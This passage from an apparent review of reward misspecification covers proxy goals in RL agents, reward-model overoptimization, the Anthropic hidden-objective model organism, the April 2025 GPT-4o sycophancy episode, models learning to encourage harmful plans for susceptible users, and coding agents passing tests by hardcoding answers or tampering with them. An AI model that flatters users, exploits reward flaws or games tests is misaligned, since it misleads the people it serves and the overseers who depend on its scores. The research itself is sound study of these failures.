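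Training levels where the cheese is not in the corner may have little effect if they are rare. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the cheese in those 990, which is 99 percent of the possible reward. If training stops within 1 percent of the best possible score, it may produce this mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that select levels by *regret*:

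regret = best achievable reward on a level − reward the policy earns there

If finding the cheese is worth 1, the mouse has a regret of 1 on each of the ten unusual levels and 0 on all the others. A method that keeps returning to high-regret levels will make the mouse practise on those ten. They prove that a policy that nearly minimizes its worst regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

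Actual training methods only approximate this. The strongest method tested prevented the failure in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it relied on an algorithm that solved each maze to find the best achievable reward. When it had to estimate that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. Methods that can only replay levels don't help if training never generates a level that separates the goals. The approach also depends on the reward being correct in unusual situations, where a hand-written reward is least likely to have been tested much.

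Designers still have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants after the pandemic begins. No one thought to vary whether there was a pandemic during training, and many such conditions stay constant in any training set.

Reading a policy can sometimes reveal that it learned the wrong goal before anyone thinks of the right test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the squares around it. The agent learned to solve a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner, but the questions in its tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. Retraining on randomized grids produced a tree that did. This method requires a policy small enough to read.

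### A fact about the data or about learning?

In the original CoinRun levels, going right and going to the coin earn the same reward, so the reward cannot have favoured either. Training on different levels can remove the failure, but the original levels do not explain why the agents learned to go right rather than to the coin. The agents did so consistently across random seeds, which suggests a bias in the network or the training method.

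The colour experiments show that the choice can also depend on luck, since repeating the same training with a new random seed could reverse an agent's preference. Agents don't have a general bias towards colour either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. Their mazes and images differed from those in the earlier experiments, and these details seem to affect which feature agents prefer.

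Both explanations are needed because the data determine which goals training can distinguish, and how strongly, while biases and chance determine which of the remaining goals the policy learns. This makes it hard to predict a proxy from the reward alone.

Correct labels can leave the same ambiguity in other kinds of training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the model may instead learn to predict the label that a human engineer would give. The two policies give different answers only on code that would fool the engineer. OpenAI cites the coin agent as a famous case of right behaviour for the wrong reason, and describes a similar proxy in language models, where a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

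### Old goals after new training

Langosco and colleagues tested agents that had finished training. Their results show that proxies carry over to new conditions, but not whether they survive further training. Brown and Young tested persistence better. They trained 96 of their agents in two stages, first to find one object and then, for another 3 million steps, to find a second one. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

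The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more, and valued the second goal's new feature less than they would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

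This is direct evidence that a learned goal can persist after it is no longer rewarded, although the conditions made persistence easier. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an attraction to the old one never reduced the agent's reward. A harder test would put both objects in the second-stage mazes and reward only the new one.

### Other systems

Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a system misgeneralizes if it could achieve the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour there fits a different goal that was also consistent with its training. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. Their definition therefore excludes an agent that goes to the wrong place because it cannot do what the designer wanted, whereas the one from Langosco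 and colleagues would include it.

In one grid game, the agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. It can pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. In another game, the agent's own progress changed its conditions. It learned to chop trees while too clumsy to exhaust them, then cut down nearly all of them once it became skilful. This left it with almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

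The researchers also tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, by prompting it with ten example dialogues in which the model asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher would still ask a question, such as what 6 was, before answering. Gopher's size makes this example relevant to the objection that such failures happen only in small models. But the test involved no reinforcement learning, so it cannot show what a reward would teach a model of that size.

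Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce the failure. One exception was an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the partner visited the spheres in a bad order instead, the agent still followed and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. The team had not intended the agent to learn this proxy, but someone still had to introduce a misleading partner to expose it.

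The other possible exception is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have had little training on harmful requests and so learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first. If they chose informative answers even when the question was harmful, the reward itself favoured such advice, and this is a case of reward misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the preferences on such questions were inconsistent, so Shah and colleagues left the classification open.

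## Learned reward models: when a higher score means worse answers

InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model. Nobody can check such a model for loopholes by reading it, as they could a hand-written formula. The policy can also learn any proxy that the reward model picked up in its own training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a policy's answers changed as its score from a reward model rose. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have been very expensive, so they used a second reward model instead, with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT work. They called it the *gold* model and treated its scores as the true measure of quality.

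The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the higher-scoring answer in each of the 100,000 pairs counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, to score well on a proxy, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Pan and colleagues had also scored agents with two rewards, but they deliberately introduced the flaws in the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues chose only the proxy's size and the amount of data, and its errors came from ordinary training.

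### A rise and then a fall

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy stays as it was. It writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy's scores determine which one to keep. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured the distance from the starting policy by KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

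With natural logarithms, choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. The fitted laws use the square root of this quantity, d = √KL. The gold score R, set to zero for the starting policy, follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α reflects how much quality improves at first, and β how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several against their data, so they describe the results without explaining them. One of them, the best-of-n formula, was also tested on new data. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

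Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.4 in reinforcement learning. The gold score stops rising when its slope, 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 log d, reaches zero. This happens at log d = 1.5, or d ≈ 4.5.

| KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| **20** | **4.5** | **1.79** |
| 49 | 7 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| **148** | **12.2** | **0** |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

At a KL of about 148, the policy is no better than it was before training, and more training makes it worse. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. A developer who watched only the training reward would therefore see steady progress both before and after the peak in answer quality.

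### Larger proxies and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Even a small drop in β, from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 41 and raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 2.24.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones brought no improvement.

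The size of the policy mattered less. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, larger networks often did more harm. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, five times apart, while Pan and colleagues varied size at least a hundredfold. Both language models had also learned from human demonstrations before optimization, which may have made them more alike than two agents trained only on a flawed reward.

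A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance from the initial policy, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with the improvement that Laidlaw and colleagues saw in the traffic simulator, since a penalty can help just by keeping the policy away from the region where the proxy fails.

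Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances from each round can be added together, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the example, a policy that reached d = 12.2 in two rounds would score about 3.4 instead of zero. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their law but did not test it.

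### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy law for the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL that the developer allows, σ the spread of gold scores among answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a constant factor, the largest achievable gain is

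σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

The formula comes from a selection problem. If answers have normally distributed quality, the best of n random answers is about σ√(2 log n) better than the average. Selecting it takes a KL of roughly log n, which gives the limit in K. The limit in M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. The lower limit determines the gain. K should therefore grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks optimizing the proxy's errors.

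Logarithms grow slowly, so extra data justifies little extra KL. If we assume p = 1 for simplicity, an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. Thus 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the KL and raises the limit on the gain by 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

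The slow growth is more certain than its exact form. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well (99.0 percent), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root fitted clearly better only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The law also describes only the best point on the quality curve, not how fast quality falls beyond it.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and also reweighted a fixed pool of answers to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As in the earlier experiment, their preferences came from the gold model. They did not train any policies, and they leave that and tests with human preferences to future work.

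### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in a reward model cannot by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores partly selects for lucky noise, so the true gain is only a fraction of the apparent one:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The real fraction is always positive, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

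Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. They had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been better. The ambiguity resembles that of the original CoinRun levels, but here it affects the reward model first, and the policy then learns from a misspecified reward.

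One sample question in the experiment was what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 or 1,000, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

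Results on single questions vary too much to show the general trend, but this question shows a weakness in the design. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The fitted curves measure how far a proxy reward model departs from the gold model, and it could depart further from human judgment.

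### Lists, jargon and vague answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people and looked for the features that cause them to disagree. They examined length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A correlation between a feature and a score would be hard to interpret because, for instance, long answers often contain more information. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Since both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel when the two are compared.

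Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 queries per feature, and their majority choice served as the human preference. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, disagreed with that majority 39.4 percent of the time on average. Random choice would disagree 50 percent of the time, and the reward models exceeded that rate for jargon and vagueness.

A strong preference for a feature is not always a mistake. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and this was the feature on which the two disagreed least. With flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did. Commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. (Flattery became a problem in a released model in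 April 2025, when OpenAI used user approval as a reward for GPT-4o.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the data that all four reward models had trained on. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model could thus have learned to reward jargon from a slight imbalance in its data, and then rewarded it even where people disliked it. In the rewritten pairs, the features had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. This is suggestive, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not change the imbalance and retrain the models from scratch to see whether the preference would disappear.

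The researchers tried to correct the finished reward models by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated version of the feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 percentage points for length, and it rose for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not overrated to begin with. A developer who penalizes a feature without checking what people want can therefore introduce a new error.

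The experiment covered only single questions in English, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models. It identifies features that the models would reward too highly. Whether a policy would learn to produce such a feature depends on how often the feature appears in its outputs during training and on what else earns reward.

### Length without a separate reward model

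Policies also provide evidence about length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The paper cites earlier work which found that DPO kept making answers longer after their quality had stopped improving.

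Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with ones written by people. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the new results well. With a loose limit on KL, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

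DPO trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same problem because the comparisons still leave most possible answers unjudged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares C with anything. DPO then requires only that training change the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If A and B began equally likely, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them meets this requirement, and so does one that almost always writes C and gives A and B the same small probability.

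A policy trained by DPO has an implicit reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its probability before training. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted this reward. Length predicted it much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models, and better in models of every size when the KL limit was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features. If so, a tight KL limit can keep a policy from moving too far from the starting model but also make it rely more on simple features such as length.

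The smallest model also began to deteriorate almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to do so. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy made little difference, but that larger reward models were harder to exploit. Under DPO, one network acts as both policy and reward model, so greater size may help by improving the network's implicit scoring of answers.

Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL, but quality still fell at high KL, so length explained only part of the decline. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, so the measured quality may include some of the same biases.

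### A model trained to please reward models

A policy rewarded for writing lists could learn just that habit, or it could learn a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, including features that training never rewarded. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced a model with this general tendency so that teams of auditors could practise finding a hidden objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how they did it.

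Researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even where it was inappropriate, and low scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. They then generated about 520,000 documents, including news articles and company memos, that presented the flaws as the findings of an Oxford study, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. The documents made clear that users did not want the answers these flaws rewarded. This training taught the model about the flaws, but at this stage it exploited them hardly more often than before.

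The researchers then fine-tuned the model on answers that exploited 47 of the flaws, and followed this with reinforcement learning on a simulated reward that had the same 47 flaws. They removed fine-tuning examples in which any of the other five could have applied, and left those five out of the simulated reward. The finished model nevertheless exploited the five substantially more often than before. One of them was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

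The model also exploited flaws that it first read about in the prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models liked blocks of computer code, and asked about an unrelated article. The model sometimes put an unnecessary code block in its answer. To check whether it would follow any preference it read about, the researchers substituted articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of other groups. Before the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, this difference was close to zero.

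This is good evidence of transfer to behaviours that training never rewarded, but the transfer depended largely on knowledge that the researchers had supplied through the invented documents. When they omitted those documents and kept the rest of the training, the model exploited the held-out and newly introduced flaws much less. An ordinary model could learn about real flaws from published research, but it would see far less material about them. The experiment shows that a language model can acquire this objective when researchers set out to instil it, but not how often a model would acquire it by accident.

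Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, obtained a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited five held-out flaws. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalized worse, which suggests that contrasts between high- and low-scoring answers helped teach the general tendency. They released the model and its training data, so outsiders can check the result. But they used the same invented documents as the original study, trained the model just as deliberately, and included several of the same researchers.

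## GPT-4o, April 2025: user approval as a reward

Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to please its graders. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a model with a similar fault when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

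By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and says this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI explained the episode in a short post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

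*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them.

### An added reward

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was or how much weight each reward had.

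OpenAI's first post presents the thumbs data as a normal part of training, while the second says the update introduced it as an additional reward. OpenAI may have used the data in some other way before, but it does not explain the difference. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second post to mean that OpenAI had not used thumbs data as a reward before. He thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

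OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually. Changes that are harmless individually can still combine badly. For example, suppose the primary reward is 0.10 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, while the user approval reward is 0.30 higher for the flattering answer. The developer gives the primary reward a weight of 0.8 and user approval a weight of 0.2. Suppose another change to training reduces the frank answer's lead under the primary reward from 0.10 to 0.06.

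| Changes made | Primary reward | User approval | Net advantage of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | – | +0.10 |
| Approval reward only | +0.08 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Other change only | +0.06 | – | +0.06 |
| **Both** | **+0.048** | **−0.06** | **−0.012** |

With either change alone, the frank answer still gets a higher reward than the flattering one, but with both, training reinforces flattery. Testers would detect this only by measuring flattery in the model that combines both changes.

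### Where approval and helpfulness diverge

Approval is a reasonable proxy for helpfulness. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can often tell when an answer ignores their question or when its code doesn't run.

Users often ask questions because they don't know the answer, and they usually rate a reply soon after reading it. Someone with a mistaken belief may dislike being corrected. Someone who wants to quit a job tonight may welcome encouragement and regret it a month later. In its first post, OpenAI blamed the model's behavior on its focus on short-term feedback, which would miss that regret.

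Agreement is a proxy feature because it tends to earn approval whether or not the user is right. A reward based on approval gives a flattering answer a high score in the same conversation where it does harm, so this is a case of reward misspecification.

### Trials that relied on the same proxy

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test that compared the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gives no figures for the evaluations or the A/B test.

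The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test. Relying on this test is much like watching only the proxy score in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it and no pre-release evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update because the results of the user trial were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

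### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

The evidence that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic comes mainly from people's use of the model after release. OpenAI found this evidence convincing enough to withdraw the model within days, but there was no sycophancy evaluation, so no measurement of the change has been published.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated its effect. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour does not show which ones mattered.

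ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, found that adding a profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Inappropriate agreement meant agreeing with a claim that called for correction or qualification. The users were synthetic, and ChatGPT's memory may work differently.

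### Varying only the approval reward

Meta also ran the kind of controlled comparison that OpenAI did not report. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

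Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Users gave 9.7 percent more hearts to the version with a lower weight on the approval reward, and 28 percent more to the version with a higher weight, than to the version trained without that reward. The answers became noticeably more positive and "bubbly", while scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models fell. With too much optimization, the model also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often gave hearts as they ended a conversation, which probably explains why the reward model scored farewells highly.

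This is strong evidence that rewarding user approval can change how a production model talks to people. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with more false claims.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing that. They used GRPO to train a much smaller model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with another language model as the grader. When the grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions suppressed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

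An experiment that predates the GPT-4o update produced more extreme results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

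The researchers built this flaw into the simulated users' responses, so the experiment cannot show how many real users reward harmful encouragement, but it does show that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. Standard tests often found no substantial increase in these models' sycophancy either.

### Do people prefer agreement to truth?

Researchers at Anthropic examined human preferences as a cause of sycophancy about 18 months before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

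They then analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of those choices, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

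Sharma and colleagues next used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This figure overstates the reward model's bias toward falsehood, because the endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the correction included no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Human raters also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

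Optimizing for the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But in a separate test, best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the Anthropic data together with two other sets of human comparisons.

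| Data | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest and often strongest when the user is right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The data therefore do not show that people generally reward flattery. But a reward model could learn to favour agreement from cases where the user is right and apply that preference where the user is wrong.

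### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Sycophancy can also arise before a model receives any reward. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores on three benchmarks were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

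One of the larger increases occurred during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which are not meant to favour agreement. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8 percent of the time after preference training, and 93.5 percent after this final stage. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it is a reason not to assume that an unwanted habit must come from the reward that most resembles it.

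These results do not contradict OpenAI's explanation, because none of the three models was trained on a thumbs reward like the one in GPT-4o. But they weaken the case for inferring a faulty preference reward from sycophancy alone. Preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Other language models that had received preference training wrote many of the SFT examples, and the new models could have picked up their habits by imitation.

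### Sycophancy in current models

More recent models still give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with each tested model for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions, half containing a false assumption and half containing a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which the tested model ended up asserting the user's claim as true.

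| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users would argue for so long, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The figures for false assumptions also include two to eight questions per model that the model got wrong in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own.

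A single sycophancy score can be misleading because models respond differently to different kinds of pressure. Huang and Zhang (*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 2026) asked models for moral verdicts and then challenged them. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without a challenge, but when the user expressed mild doubt, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for mild doubt. Across ten models, a model's rank under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to its rank under the other.

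Sycophancy does not fall steadily from one model generation to the next either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

### Acquisition without a test of transfer or persistence

The GPT-4o case supports the claim that production models acquire proxy features, although OpenAI only inferred the cause. Meta's comparison, in which only the approval reward varied, makes that inference more plausible.

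The case does not test transfer. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data came from ChatGPT conversations, which is also where the sycophancy appeared. OpenAI does not identify any kind of prompt to which the new reward did not apply, so it is not possible to check whether the behaviour also appeared on unrewarded prompts.

Whether the habit would persist without the thumbs reward is also untested, because OpenAI went back to an older model instead of removing the reward and training the new one further. Sycophancy in later models could have other causes, so it is not evidence that this habit survived. Even so, by 2 May 2025, almost a year before its post about goblins, OpenAI had publicly named a reward as a likely cause of an unwanted habit in a released model.

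## Coding tasks: passing the tests instead of solving the problem

Automatic tests avoid one weakness of thumbs-up ratings, because an agreeable tone doesn't affect whether a program passes. A *unit test* runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, says that running code against unit tests gives a "reliable and scalable learning signal".

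Passing the tests is only a proxy for working code, as Rogero notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests check three lists. A function that stores the three expected answers passes every test but is useless on any other list.

The tests can also be wrong. For some of its tasks, the Qwen Team had models write many candidate tests and kept those that agreed best with a set of independently generated solutions. This method needs no human labour, but if most of the solutions misread the problem in the same way, training on the selected tests will reward that misreading.

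A model that works as an *agent*, running commands on a computer over many steps, may also be able to interfere with the tests or find a copy of the correct solution. This is reward misspecification, because either approach earns the same reward as solving the problem.

### Where cheating earns the most

The GRPO formula shows which problems encourage cheating most. Suppose answers come in groups of eight, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and exactly one answer in each group passes by cheating.

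| Honest passes | Cheating passes | Failures | Advantage of the cheating answer |
|---|---|---|---|
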